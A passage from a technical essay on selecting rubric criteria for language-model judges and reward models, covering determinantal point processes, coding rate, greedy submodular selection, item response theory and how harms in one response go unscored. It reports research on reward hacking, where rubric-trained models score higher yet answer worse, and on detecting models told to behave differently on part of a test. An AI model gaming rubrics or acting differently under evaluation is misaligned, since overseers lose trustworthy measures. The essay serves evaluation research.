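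Repetition also distorts the label. If the judge is wrong to hold sarcasm against a reply, three similar criteria count that mistake three times.

### Determinantal point processes

A *determinantal point process* (DPP) is a method of drawing a random subset in which varied sets are more likely than repetitive ones. It measures variety with a determinant, a single number computed from a square table of similarities. For two criteria with similarity $s$, the calculation is

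$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2.$$

The determinant is 1 for two unrelated criteria and 0 for two identical ones. Each criterion can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, with similar criteria pointing in similar directions. The determinant is then the squared area of the parallelogram that has the two arrows as sides, and it shrinks to zero as the arrows line up. With more criteria, it is a squared volume.

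This version ignores how well each criterion separates the responses. To include that, stretch each arrow to the length of its gap. Two criteria with gaps $d_1$ and $d_2$ then score

$$d_1^2\,d_2^2\,(1-s^2).$$

The table applies this to two pairs from the Chandler example. The gaps are real and the similarities are invented.

| Pair of criteria | Gaps | Similarity | Sum of gaps | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
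| Not rude, not judgemental | 1.76 and 1.61 | 0.9 | 3.37 | 1.53 |
| Not rude, fosters community | 1.76 and 0.80 | 0.1 | 2.56 | 1.96 |

Maximum-discrepancy selection would choose the first pair, but selecting by determinant would choose the second. The determinant result is sensitive to the similarities, however. If the criteria in the first pair had a similarity of 0.85 instead of 0.9, that pair would score 2.23 and be chosen instead.

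Choosing more varied criteria might not have changed the Chandler label, because none of the 100 criteria in the pool measures whether a response stays in the role the user requested. The closest ones measure whether it solves the user's actual problem and shows creativity, and a method that picks varied criteria would not particularly favor them.

Finding the set with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large pool. A DPP avoids the search by drawing a set at random, with probability proportional to its determinant. It would draw the varied pair in the table about 1.3 times as often as the repetitive one, so a single draw can still return near-duplicates.

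### Similar wording and similar scores

Li and colleagues used a DPP only to build their pool of criteria. GPT-4 wrote 400 criteria after reading material that included the Collective Constitutional AI principles, the PKU harm categories and a White House executive order on AI safety. They then turned each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and used a DPP on the embeddings to select 100 of the 400.

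The final pool still contains a lot of repetition. One criterion is about clarifying that the response comes from an AI system, and another is about stating its AI origin. Several others cover privacy, and several cover politeness. One possible reason is that GPT-4's list covered fewer than 100 distinct subjects, in which case any selection of 100 would contain repeats. The selection formula ignores overlap, so it can't correct the repetition.

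A few months earlier, in *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models*, the same group (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had measured similarity differently, by comparing the scores that criteria produced. They were choosing texts to train language models on. For each subject, GPT-4 wrote 50 criteria for a good training text, and the small model Llama3-8B scored 10,000 texts on all of them. A DPP then drew ten criteria whose scores across those texts differed from one another. The team scored all one million texts in its collection on those ten criteria and trained a model on 20,000 of them, favouring those with high average scores.

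The table gives the trained models' test scores in percent. The last column is for ten criteria that GPT-4 wrote after being told to make them uncorrelated.

| Subject | All 50 criteria | Ten at random | Ten drawn by DPP | Ten "uncorrelated" criteria from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 51.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 50.9 |
| Medicine | 29.6 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 38.5 | 39.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
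| Code | 45.8 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 43.2 |

Criteria chosen by the DPP beat random ones by 1.5 to 2.6 points on average over three trials. This is better evidence for variety than the RuleAdapter experiments, which never compared a varied set of five criteria with a repetitive one. But it comes from a different task, and the medical scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

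GPT-4 was poor at identifying which criteria overlap. Li and colleagues used a measure that is 0 when no two criteria's scores are correlated and about 0.95 when all ten criteria's scores are identical. The criteria GPT-4 chose as uncorrelated for code scored 0.65, worse than two random sets (0.59 and 0.58) and the DPP's set (0.54).

Low correlation may not be enough. In another test, GPT-4 picked ten of the 50 medical criteria, and their scores were less correlated than those of the DPP's ten (0.40 against 0.55). Yet the resulting model scored 29.4, no better than with random criteria. The 0.40 may be unreliable, because two other figures in the same table are identical to figures from a different experiment and may be copying errors.

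Whether two criteria seem to repeat each other can depend on whether you compare their wording or their scores. "Promotes cybersecurity measures" and "promotes awareness of privacy rights" name different subjects, but in the armed-forces handbook example, a single bullet point in response A probably produced the large gaps on both. "Is brief" and "is detailed" are both about length, so their embeddings may be close, but a response that scores high on one will usually score low on the other. Li and colleagues preferred comparing scores because the same criteria can be strongly correlated in one task and unrelated in another.

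Scores can make different criteria look redundant when nearly every response passes. Suppose 1,000 responses are scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure on two safeguards, one against encouraging self-harm and one against explicit sexual content. Five responses break the first safeguard and a different five break the second. Both columns of scores are almost all ones, so their cosine similarity (how closely they point in the same direction as vectors) is 0.995, and the determinant for the pair is about 0.01. A DPP would treat the safeguards as near-duplicates and rarely keep both, although no response breaks both. Scoring failures as 1 and passes as 0 would give a similarity of zero.

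The DPP in the data-selection paper used raw scores in this way. Subtracting each criterion's average first, as a correlation does, solves the problem because the two safeguards then have near-zero similarity whichever way they are scored.

Text similarity takes much less work to measure, since a developer can compute it once for the whole pool of criteria without rating any responses. Score similarity requires a batch of responses rated on every criterion. The RuleAdapter team already had such a batch from training its selector, so it could have checked which of its 100 criteria repeated each other in practice.

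### Coding rate

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses text similarity to decide which criteria to keep and how many. The method, Auto-Rubric, starts from pairs of responses already labeled with a preference. For each pair, a language model writes criteria that explain why the preferred response is better. It then checks whether a judge using those criteria would choose the preferred response and, if not, revises the criteria up to ten times.

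This produces a large and repetitive pool, which the team reduces by maximising the *coding rate*. Let $E_S$ be a table whose columns are the embeddings of the criteria in a set $S$, and let $|S|$ be the number of criteria. The coding rate is

$$C(S) = \tfrac12 \log\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |S|}\,E_S^{\top}E_S\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$, which the team set to 0.5, controls how finely the measure distinguishes between embeddings. As with a DPP, the determinant grows as the criteria spread out in meaning. The formula contains no gaps, because the team has already checked that the criteria can identify the preferred response.

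With embeddings of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a second criterion raises the rate by 0.29 if its similarity to the first is 0.1, and by 0.07 if the similarity is 0.9. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate unchanged. Adding a criterion can also lower the rate, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. For example, two unrelated criteria have a rate of 1.10, and adding a copy of one lowers it to 1.07.

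The team builds its set *greedily*, repeatedly adding the criterion that raises the coding rate most. It processes ten labelled pairs at a time and stops once the gain has been below 0.002 for two batches in a row. In the main experiment, the gain turned negative at the sixth batch, so the process ended after the seventh, with 70 labelled pairs and about 60 criteria. A language model then grouped these criteria under five broad headings.

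The rule detects when new criteria stop adding new meanings to the set, which is different from when they stop improving the judge's decisions. Xie and colleagues therefore read too much into this early stop when they take it as a sign that a small set of principles governs human preferences. The stopping point also depends on $\varepsilon$, as they acknowledge.

Qwen3-32B scored 82.3% on RewardBench 2 when it judged with criteria selected by coding rate, and 79.1% with randomly selected ones. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the scores were 88.1% and 86.8%. Repeating the whole procedure five times gave standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.22 points, so luck is unlikely to explain either difference.

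The judge scored 75.6% on RewardBench 2 without any criteria, so random criteria accounted for about half of the improvement. Another method that also extracts principles from preference labels scored slightly higher on that benchmark, at 82.6%, but averaged 2.7 points lower across four benchmarks.

The method uses the same fixed list of criteria for every comparison. Its results show that removing repeats helps a general list, but they don't show that it would help when choosing five criteria for a particular pair of responses.

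### How close greedy selection comes to the best set

To pick five criteria from 100, greedy selection evaluates 100 candidates, then 99, and so on, for a total of 490. An exhaustive search would evaluate about 75 million sets. Greedy selection can choose a worse set, because the best first choice may not belong to the best set.

There is a limit to that cost when the value of a set has two properties. Adding a criterion must never lower the value, and returns must diminish, so that a criterion adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one containing it. Mathematicians call the second property *submodularity*. Writing $F$ for the value, it means that whenever $S$ is part of $T$ and $j$ is in neither,

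$$F(S \cup \{j\}) - F(S) \;\geq\; F(T \cup \{j\}) - F(T).$$

Greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value, if an empty set is worth zero. At any step, adding all $r$ criteria from the best set would bring the greedy set up to at least the best possible value. Because returns diminish, at least one of those criteria must close at least $1/r$ of the remaining shortfall by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $r$ steps, the shortfall is therefore at most $(1-1/r)^r$ of the best value, which is always less than $1/e$. For a budget of five criteria, greedy selection achieves at least 67% of the best value.

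The guarantee doesn't cover the coding rate as Xie's team defines it, because adding a criterion can lower the rate. Dividing by a fixed budget instead of the current number of criteria would fix this.

Adding a criterion never lowers mutual information, but the gains don't always diminish. Suppose the votes of two criteria are independent fair coin flips, and response A is better exactly when the votes agree. Either vote alone provides no information about which response is better, but together they provide one full bit. Greedy selection adds one criterion at a time, so it has no basis for choosing either.

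Andreas Krause and Carlos Guestrin proved in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) that returns do diminish under certain independence conditions. A naive Bayes model, in which the observations are independent once the truth is fixed, meets these conditions. The previous section's example of three unequally reliable votes is such a model. Greedy selection would start with the most informative vote and end with a pair that provides 0.510 bits, 93% of the 0.549 bits from the best pair.

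Similar criteria violate this independence assumption, so the 63% guarantee may not hold for them. Greedy selection may still work well, but a developer would have to test it.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, also warn that when observations are valued by how much they improve a decision, rather than by how many bits they provide, their value can fail to show diminishing returns. This can happen even in naive Bayes models, because it may take several observations to change a decision. Suppose the first criterion favours A by 1.76 and the remaining candidates all have gaps of 0.7. One or two of them can never reverse the label, but three can, since $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$. A greedy method that measured only the accuracy of the label would assign no benefit to adding the first of the three.

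### Variety and serious faults

A varied set covers many topics, but neither the determinant nor the coding rate includes how serious a breach would be. Weighting criteria by their gaps can make this worse, because the determinant squares the gaps. In the burning pan example, the gap for the friendly closing line was twice the gap for reducing harm, so the closing line would count four times as much.

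The variety of criteria also depends on the data they come from. The five headings that Xie and colleagues derived from general conversations cover accuracy, following instructions, clarity, completeness and consistency of tone. None is about harm, even though the search for criteria had stopped because it was producing nothing new. The headings from a second dataset did include one on ethical responsibility.

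The judge's safety score on RewardBench 2 still rose from 77.1% to 87.5% with the first set, so general criteria can help with safety. But the score didn't improve on the part of RM-Bench that tests whether a judge prefers helpful answers when the request is harmless. The team warns that criteria from general chat may not suit specialised areas such as adversarial safety.

Removing repeated criteria can also make a serious fault count for less, because the repeats give it extra weight. Suppose one version of the armed-forces handbook published a soldier's home address. If three of the five criteria covered privacy and each favoured the other version by the maximum of 2 points, that version would lead by 6, and the remaining two criteria could offset at most 4. A varied set might keep only one privacy criterion, which would reduce the lead to 2. If the other four criteria each favoured the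 version with the address by 0.6, they would total 2.4, and the version with the address would win.

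## Choosing the next criterion from the verdicts so far

The judge can check one criterion at a time, using each verdict to help choose the next. Some computerised exams work this way, giving students a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The statistics behind these exams, known as *item response theory*, include a formula for how much the next answer is likely to reveal. Two research groups applied this formula to criteria in 2026. The formula can save a useful number of ratings, but it ranks criteria very low if responses rarely break them.

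### Difficulty, discrimination and information

In a school test, item response theory describes each student by an ability and each question by two numbers. A question's *difficulty* is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its *discrimination* is how steeply that chance rises around that point. To use the theory on criteria, treat each response as a student and each criterion as a question. Ability becomes the response's overall quality $z$, and the response satisfies criterion $j$ with probability

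$$P_j(z) = F\bigl(a_j(z - b_j)\bigr),$$

where $b_j$ is the difficulty, $a_j$ is the discrimination, and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The usual choices for $F$ are the logistic function and the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$.

The discrimination parameter describes only the criterion. Whether the criterion separates two particular responses also depends on their quality, since even a criterion with a steep curve gives the same verdict on two responses that are both far above its midpoint.

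*Fisher information* measures how precisely a verdict can be expected to locate a response's quality:

$$I_j(z) = \frac{P_j'(z)^2}{P_j(z)\,(1-P_j(z))}.$$

The numerator is the squared slope of the curve, which is large when a small change in quality greatly changes the chance of passing. The denominator is the variance of a pass-or-fail verdict. If verdicts are independent once quality is fixed, their information adds up, and the standard error of the quality estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With the logistic curve, the formula reduces to $a_j^2 P_j(1-P_j)$, so it ranks criteria of equal discrimination in the same order as a variance filter.

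The table compares two criteria for a response of quality 0, using the curve $\Phi$. Both criteria have a discrimination of 1. One has difficulty 0, and the other has difficulty −3, like a safeguard that almost every response satisfies. The last two rows show how strongly each verdict would push the quality estimate up or down.

| | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing | 1 in 2 | 1 in 740 |
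| Fisher information | 0.64 | 0.015 |
| Push from a pass | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Push from a failure | 0.80 | 3.28 |

A failure on the safeguard is four times as strong a signal as a failure on the ordinary criterion. But Fisher information averages the squared signal strength over both outcomes, and failures on the safeguard are so rare that it provides only about 1/44 as much information as the ordinary criterion. If the pool has enough criteria of middling difficulty to fill the budget, the judge never checks the safeguard. Yazdani and colleagues point out that, more generally, expected information and the evidence in an actual verdict can rank criteria differently.

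The safeguard would also provide little information under a logistic curve, where a criterion with the same failure rate has only 1/185 of the information of one at its midpoint. Raising the safeguard's discrimination from 1 to 2 doesn't help either. Its information peak becomes higher but narrower, and at quality 0 its information falls from 0.015 to less than a millionth, because under the model almost no response of that quality would then fail.

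### The adaptive loop

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard cycle for testing a language model on medical questions. The test starts with a random question, estimates the model's ability from the answer, picks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule.

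Yazdani's team adapted this cycle to reinforcement learning in a method called Rubric Response Theory (RRT). The model in training writes eight responses to each prompt, and GPT-5.5 gives each response a pass or fail on each criterion. The loop has four steps:

1. A small network reads the prompt and each criterion's text and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. It doesn't read the responses.
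2. Each response starts with an estimated quality of 0, the centre of a bell curve that describes how quality varies.
3. For every unchecked criterion, the method adds up the information at the eight current estimates. The judge then checks all eight responses on the criterion with the highest total.
4. The verdicts update the eight estimates, and the loop returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

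If the first criterion has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a pass moves a response's estimate from 0 to 0.51 and a failure moves it to −0.51. A harder criterion is then more useful for testing a response that passed. The final estimates become the rewards.

The same pass also reduces the safeguard's information for that response from 0.015 to 0.003. Because the model has only one scale, passing any criterion, even one about clear formatting, lowers its estimate of the chance of a safety failure.

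The team fitted the network to verdicts that the judge had already given on other responses. Fitting took 0.9 to 7.6 hours per dataset on one graphics processor, not including the judging itself. The predictions were only moderately good, with correlations between predicted and actual difficulty ranging from 0.38 to 0.48 across four datasets.

### How many ratings RRT saved

Training depends on how far each response's reward lies above or below its group's average. Yazdani and colleagues therefore asked how many criteria the judge must check before these relative rewards have an average correlation of 95% with those from checking every criterion. The table gives the share of criteria the judge could skip, averaged over the four datasets.

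| How the next criterion was chosen | Responses from trained models | Responses from untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Highest discrimination | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Most information at quality 0, without updating | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| Most information, updated after each verdict | 21.0% | 18.5% |

Choosing criteria by information doubled the saving compared with random choice, but nearly all of the gain came from the predicted difficulty and discrimination. Updating after each verdict added 1.7 points for trained models and subtracted 1.1 for untrained ones. A developer could reasonably skip the updates and send the judge all the chosen criteria at once instead of waiting for each verdict.

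The 21% saving in the judge's work could in principle be much larger. Depending on the dataset and the model, between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. Under an ordinary weighted total, those criteria cancel out of the comparison, so a perfect predictor could skip them all. RRT's rewards are more complicated, because a unanimous verdict can still change the distances between estimates. Even so, much of the shortfall probably arises because it is hard to tell from a criterion's text whether these eight responses will differ on it.

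Adaptive tests can skip far more questions when they measure a whole chat model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) needed only about ten questions to recover a model's score on several safety benchmarks, 97% to 99% fewer than the full set. Those benchmarks have hundreds of questions about similar behaviour, while the medical and science rubrics in the RRT experiments have around 30 criteria per prompt, and each may be the only one that checks a particular fact.

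### Training on half the criteria

The annotation budget can be cut further if the results don't have to match full judging as closely. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different budgets and measured the share of available rubric points its new responses earned, averaged over the four datasets.

| Scoring | Criteria judged in training | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 70.0% |
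| Weighted total | All | 73.8% |
| Weighted total | Random half | 71.4% |
| RRT | All | 75.2% |
| RRT | 80%, chosen by information | 74.9% |
| RRT | Half, chosen by information | 73.9% |
| RRT | Random half | 73.2% |

RRT using half the criteria matched the weighted total using all of them. This cut judge requests by 49% on the medical and science prompts, and shortened each training step by 23.5% on the medical prompts and 28.7% on the science prompts.

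Selection accounts for the smaller part of that result. When a random half of the criteria was checked, switching from a weighted total to RRT's scoring raised the result by 1.8 points. Choosing the half by information raised it by another 0.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of 0.7 could be partly luck. The benefit of the scoring may not carry over to other models. When every criterion was judged, RRT did about as well as the weighted total on two other models, with criteria satisfaction 0.2 points lower on one and 0.1 points higher on the other.

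### A reusable bank of criteria

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, used item response theory to build a fixed list of criteria for ranking AI systems, such as tools that write financial research reports. Before considering information, they filter out criteria that judges can't apply consistently. If all the judges agree on $n$ of the $m$ outputs they rate on a criterion, its *measurability* is

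$$\frac{1+n}{2+m},$$

and the strictest filter keeps criteria that score at least 0.80. With 15 outputs, a criterion with 13 agreements scores 0.82 and stays, while one with 12 scores 0.76 and goes.

This replaced an earlier rule that judges must agree on every output. That rule deletes more good criteria as the number of systems grows. If three judges each make a mistake 4.5% of the time, a perfectly clear criterion has about a 25% chance of being kept after ten outputs and a 0.4% chance after 40. On one set of high-risk tasks, the earlier rule combined with a variance filter left no criteria.

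On legal tasks with human labels, the new filter raised agreement between the judges' majority verdict and the human label from 0.604 to 0.743, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does this by removing contentious criteria and doesn't make the judges more accurate on any particular one. At the same threshold, it removed more than half of the criteria in two sets of financial tasks. It also can't detect a mistake that all the judges share. The language-model judges gave a positive verdict on 56% to 63% of the legal items, while people did so on 47%. A criterion's measurability barely predicted whether the judges would agree with people on it (a correlation of 0.127).

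From the criteria that pass the filter, Chen's team picks a *bank* by greedy selection. Each step adds the criterion that most increases

$$\sum_g \pi_g \log\bigl(1 + I_S(\theta_g)\bigr),$$

where $I_S(\theta_g)$ is the total information of the set $S$ at ability level $\theta_g$, and $\pi_g$ is the weight given to that level. The logarithm makes extra information worth less at levels that the bank already covers. Returns therefore diminish, and greedy selection has the 63% guarantee from the previous section.

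On financial decision-support tasks, the bank needed 49 criteria to rank 15 systems with a target correlation of 0.95 with the reference ranking, while random selection needed 131. On evidence-gathering tasks, the bank needed 28 and random selection needed 51. Difficulty probably accounts for most of the gain, since a simpler model with equal discrimination for every criterion fitted as well or better in five of the six datasets. The RRT results support this, because choosing by discrimination alone saved little over random choice.

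### Choosing for a single pair

Neither method looks for differences between two particular responses. Li and colleagues' selector, which predicts the largest gaps, takes both responses as input, while RRT's network receives only the judge's verdicts on them. Suppose the pool in the burning pan example contains "warns against using water" and nearly every response to such prompts gives the warning. Li's selector could detect that response B leaves it out. RRT would predict a low difficulty and rank the criterion near last, unless B did badly enough on other criteria to lower its estimated quality. That might not happen, because B is friendly and easy to read.

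Locating two responses on a scale is also different from finding out which is better. Suppose RRT estimates their qualities at 2 and −2, and two criteria with a discrimination of 1 remain. A criterion of difficulty 0 would give the responses different verdicts 96% of the time, and one of difficulty 2 only 50% of the time. Yet the second has more total information, 0.64 against 0.26, because it better locates the response at quality 2. If the estimates are right, choosing the second criterion does little harm, since the comparison is already nearly settled. It does more harm if the early criteria missed what separates the responses.

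Chen's bank is even less like choosing criteria for a particular pair, because it uses the same criteria for every future system. It ranks systems well partly because each system's score combines many responses. The team also tested it on 1,314 individual outputs from legal tasks, where its rank correlation, summarised over 12 budgets, was 0.315, compared with 0.205 for random selection. On the financial decision-support tasks, the bank scored 0.912 on the same measure. The team could separate only 9.81% of the pairs of legal outputs with statistical confidence.

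### When one scale isn't enough

Both methods assume that all the criteria measure one shared quality, so a better response is more likely to satisfy each of them. The assumption fails when, for example, a response is helpful but dangerous. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics that meet this assumption.

Suppose a user asks for a strong home-made drain cleaner, and the response gives clear, complete and polite instructions for mixing two products that together release poisonous gas. The response satisfies three ordinary criteria of difficulty 0 but breaks the safeguard of difficulty −3. If the judge never checks the safeguard, RRT's formula estimates the response's quality at 0.94. If the judge checks it, the estimate drops to −0.23. But a harmless response that satisfies the safeguard and only one of the three ordinary criteria gets −0.27, so the dangerous response still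 ranks higher. The formula bases the penalty on how surprising the failure is and doesn't account for how much damage the gas would do.

Ordinary weighted sums have a similar weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that points from easy criteria can make up for failing an essential one, and that training can push a model to exploit this.

The assumption fails in a different way if better responses break a safeguard more often. A more capable model might give more usable instructions for something dangerous, so the chance of passing would fall as quality rises. RRT's network can predict only positive discrimination, so it can't represent this pattern. Chen and colleagues exclude criteria with negative discrimination, arguing that they add noise to the ranking, but in a mixed pool such a criterion could be the one that detects dangerous responses.

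Yazdani's team tested how well a single quality fits its own data, which came from medical, scientific and general rubrics. Fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the mutual information between pairs of verdicts. Most of the rest was among criteria with similar wording, as one would expect from overlapping criteria. This supports the model, but it had little to explain, because the average correlation between two criteria's verdicts was only 0.04 to 0.12. The other verdicts also only weakly predict one that the judge skips. Given one response that passes a criterion and one that fails it, RRT correctly identified which was which from their other verdicts 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

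Safety benchmarks offer a harder test, with chat models as the students and harmful requests as the questions. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best single-ability version gave the true result a typical probability of 72%. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text raised that to 77%. So even refusing harmful requests isn't quite one skill, and two models with the same total can differ sharply on a particular behaviour.

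The problem gets worse when a test combines different goals. Across eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. Models that did well on two of the benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless requests that sounded dangerous, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A pool with criteria for both helpfulness and caution could contain the same conflict, and then there would be no single scale on which a higher-scoring response was more likely to pass each criterion.

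Some evidence supports using a single dimension. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that one dimension fitted models' refusals well on MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark, though the result was borderline on a second benchmark. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one dimension may be enough for tests of capability, since language models all learn by predicting internet text. One dimension may therefore be adequate for a narrow set of criteria, but these results don't justify using it for a pool that covers topics as different as politeness and poisonous gas.

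In item response theory, a *person-fit* statistic detects answer patterns that don't fit the scale, such as a student failing easy questions but passing hard ones, which can be a sign of cheating. Fonseca Rivera's team used one to detect models instructed to behave differently on part of a test. It caught at least 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. The drain-cleaner response has a similar pattern. But the statistic could flag it only if the judge had checked the safeguard, and neither selection method includes the content constraints that exam designers use to make an adaptive test cover every topic.

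Both teams mention models with more than one quality dimension as future work. Yazdani and colleagues say that several quality targets could accommodate rubrics with explicit trade-offs. Chen and colleagues say that if a single dimension fits badly, each criterion needs a separate discrimination for each dimension. They add that on safety-critical tasks the aim should also change to minimising the expected harm from undetected violations. They haven't tested this because their benchmarks don't record how harmful each violation would be.

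Separate scales for helpfulness and safety would stop a polite tone from counting as evidence that a response is safe. But they wouldn't by themselves move the safeguard up the list, because its information is still 0.015 at a safety level where only one response in 740 fails it.

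## How a harm in only one response goes unchecked

A *one-sided harm* is present in one of the two responses and absent from the other. Maximum-discrepancy selection is good at finding such harms if the judge has rated the whole pool. Suppose two models write the armed-forces handbook from the earlier example, and one proposes a viral challenge in which followers film themselves swimming underwater on a single breath, which can make them black out and drown. Li and colleagues' pool has a criterion against glorifying dangerous stunts or challenges. If the judge rates the safe handbook 0.9 on this criterion and the other −0.9, the gap is 1.8, which few other criteria will exceed.

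In the preprint's three worked examples, the smallest gap among the five chosen criteria ranged from 0.53 to 0.65. At the team's relevance weight of 2, a criterion for a harm with a gap of 1.1 would have been chosen in every example, even if it had been the least relevant in the pool.

A random draw of five criteria would include the one on stunts only 5% of the time. Even if three criteria in the pool covered the harm, the draw would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time.

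A *shared harm* creates no gap between the two responses' scores. If both handbooks propose the swimming challenge, both score about −0.9 on the criterion, so the method checks other criteria instead. Skipping the criterion doesn't distort the comparison, since the challenge is no reason to prefer either handbook. But the label still marks one handbook as better, and a reward model that learns only from comparisons can't learn from this pair that the challenge is dangerous.

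A harm that is worse in one response can also look like a shared harm. The rating measures how sure the judge is that a response breaks a criterion, not how badly it does so. If one handbook names the town where a soldier lives and the other prints his full address, the judge may be almost certain that both breach his privacy. The gap is then close to zero, although the second breach is far worse.

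Nobody has counted how often maximum-discrepancy selection misses a harm that appears in only one response. The gaps and scores in this section are therefore calculated with Li and colleagues' formula, using ratings that are invented unless they come from the preprint's examples. The measurements come from other systems, most of which check every criterion on their lists.

### No criterion covers the harm

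No selection method can choose a criterion that isn't in the pool. Li and colleagues' 100 criteria include ones on cultural appropriation, voting rights and showing no envy of human achievements, but none mentions weapons, explosives, poisons or the sexual abuse of children. The closest are general, such as reducing risk to everyone involved, condemning violence and protecting vulnerable people. A general criterion can still show a difference between the responses if the judge recognises the danger. If one response includes a recipe for a drain cleaner that gives off poisonous gas, the judge would have to recognise that the ingredients react, and the wording of "reduces risk" wouldn't prompt it to check.

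*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, lists "missing criteria" among the faults a rubric can have. A criterion is missing when the prompt implies a requirement that a judge could check, but no rubric item covers it. The swimming challenge would be even harder to anticipate, because nothing in a request for a public-relations handbook implies a need to check for dangerous stunts.

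Lists of criteria written by language models leave out many that people would include. *RubricBench* (2026) compared such lists with ones that people had written for the same prompts. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and it probably did best because it started from broad headings that people had chosen. Another method kept its lists to an average of 4.4 criteria, close to Li and colleagues' budget of five, and lost coverage as a result. Of the models' criteria, 17.9% had the lowest score for necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. These figures cover requirements of every kind, so they don't show what share of harms a generated list would miss.

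Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into those that reward a response for containing something and those that check for errors or unwanted content. The second kind carried only 8.6% of the weight. Their explanation is that a rubric can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain, but listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder. Li and colleagues' pool has a similar but milder imbalance. By a rough count, 15 of its 100 criteria require a response to avoid something, and the rest require a quality or an attitude.

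Mahmoud's team then trained a model on medical prompts using criteria of this kind and a strong judge. Three leading models compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.10 lower for relevance. The team calls its evidence for the cause correlational because it didn't add the missing criteria and train again.

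An incomplete list of criteria can also be worse than no list. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which carelessly generated criteria cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, a test of language models as judges.

### The judge overlooks it

If the judge wrongly passes the harmful response, the gap between the two ratings disappears. The selector then learns to skip the criterion in similar pairs. Even if it chooses the criterion, the same judge can repeat the mistake when it labels the pair.

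Missing warnings are especially easy to overlook. *MetaRubric* calls it "vacuous credit" when a judge gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing. If response B in the burning pan example told the user to "always take care with hot oil", a judge might rate it nearly as highly as the response with the real warning about water.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion and all three stronger judges rejected it. In 17.9% of them, the training judge had inferred a claim that the response never made. In another 21.1%, it had accepted text on the same broad topic in place of the specific point the criterion required. A better judge makes fewer of these mistakes. On medical prompts, 10.3% of all verdicts from GPT-4o-mini were wrongly favourable, compared with 4.8% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

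A judge may also be too lenient with its own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an output broke a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. On a medical benchmark, the bias was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault than for those that reward a strength.

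This matters here because Llama3-70B was both Li and colleagues' judge and one of the six models that wrote the responses. Its own response is in five of the 15 pairs for each prompt. We don't know whether it favoured its own responses, and Pombal and colleagues' results for two newer Llama models are mixed. Both models were somewhat lenient towards their own code, but on the medical benchmark they were 20% and 29% less likely to pass their own failures than unrelated models' failures.

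The choice of judge can matter about as much as the training itself. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with the same medical criteria under five judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

### Harms that nobody asked about

In the opening example, the safe handbook scored 0.9 for not glorifying dangerous stunts. But it doesn't mention stunts, so the judge might answer "Irrelevant" and give it a rating near 0. The gap between the two handbooks can then be no larger than 1. If the judge puts 85% on "No" and 5% on "Yes" for the other handbook, that handbook scores −0.80 and the gap is 0.80, less than half of the original 1.8.

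It isn't clear how a judge scores a response that doesn't mention what a criterion prohibits. Li and colleagues describe both replies in the Chandler example as satisfying the criterion against explicit sexual content, because neither had any. If the judge treats stunts the same way, the safe handbook gets a "Yes" and the gap stays large.

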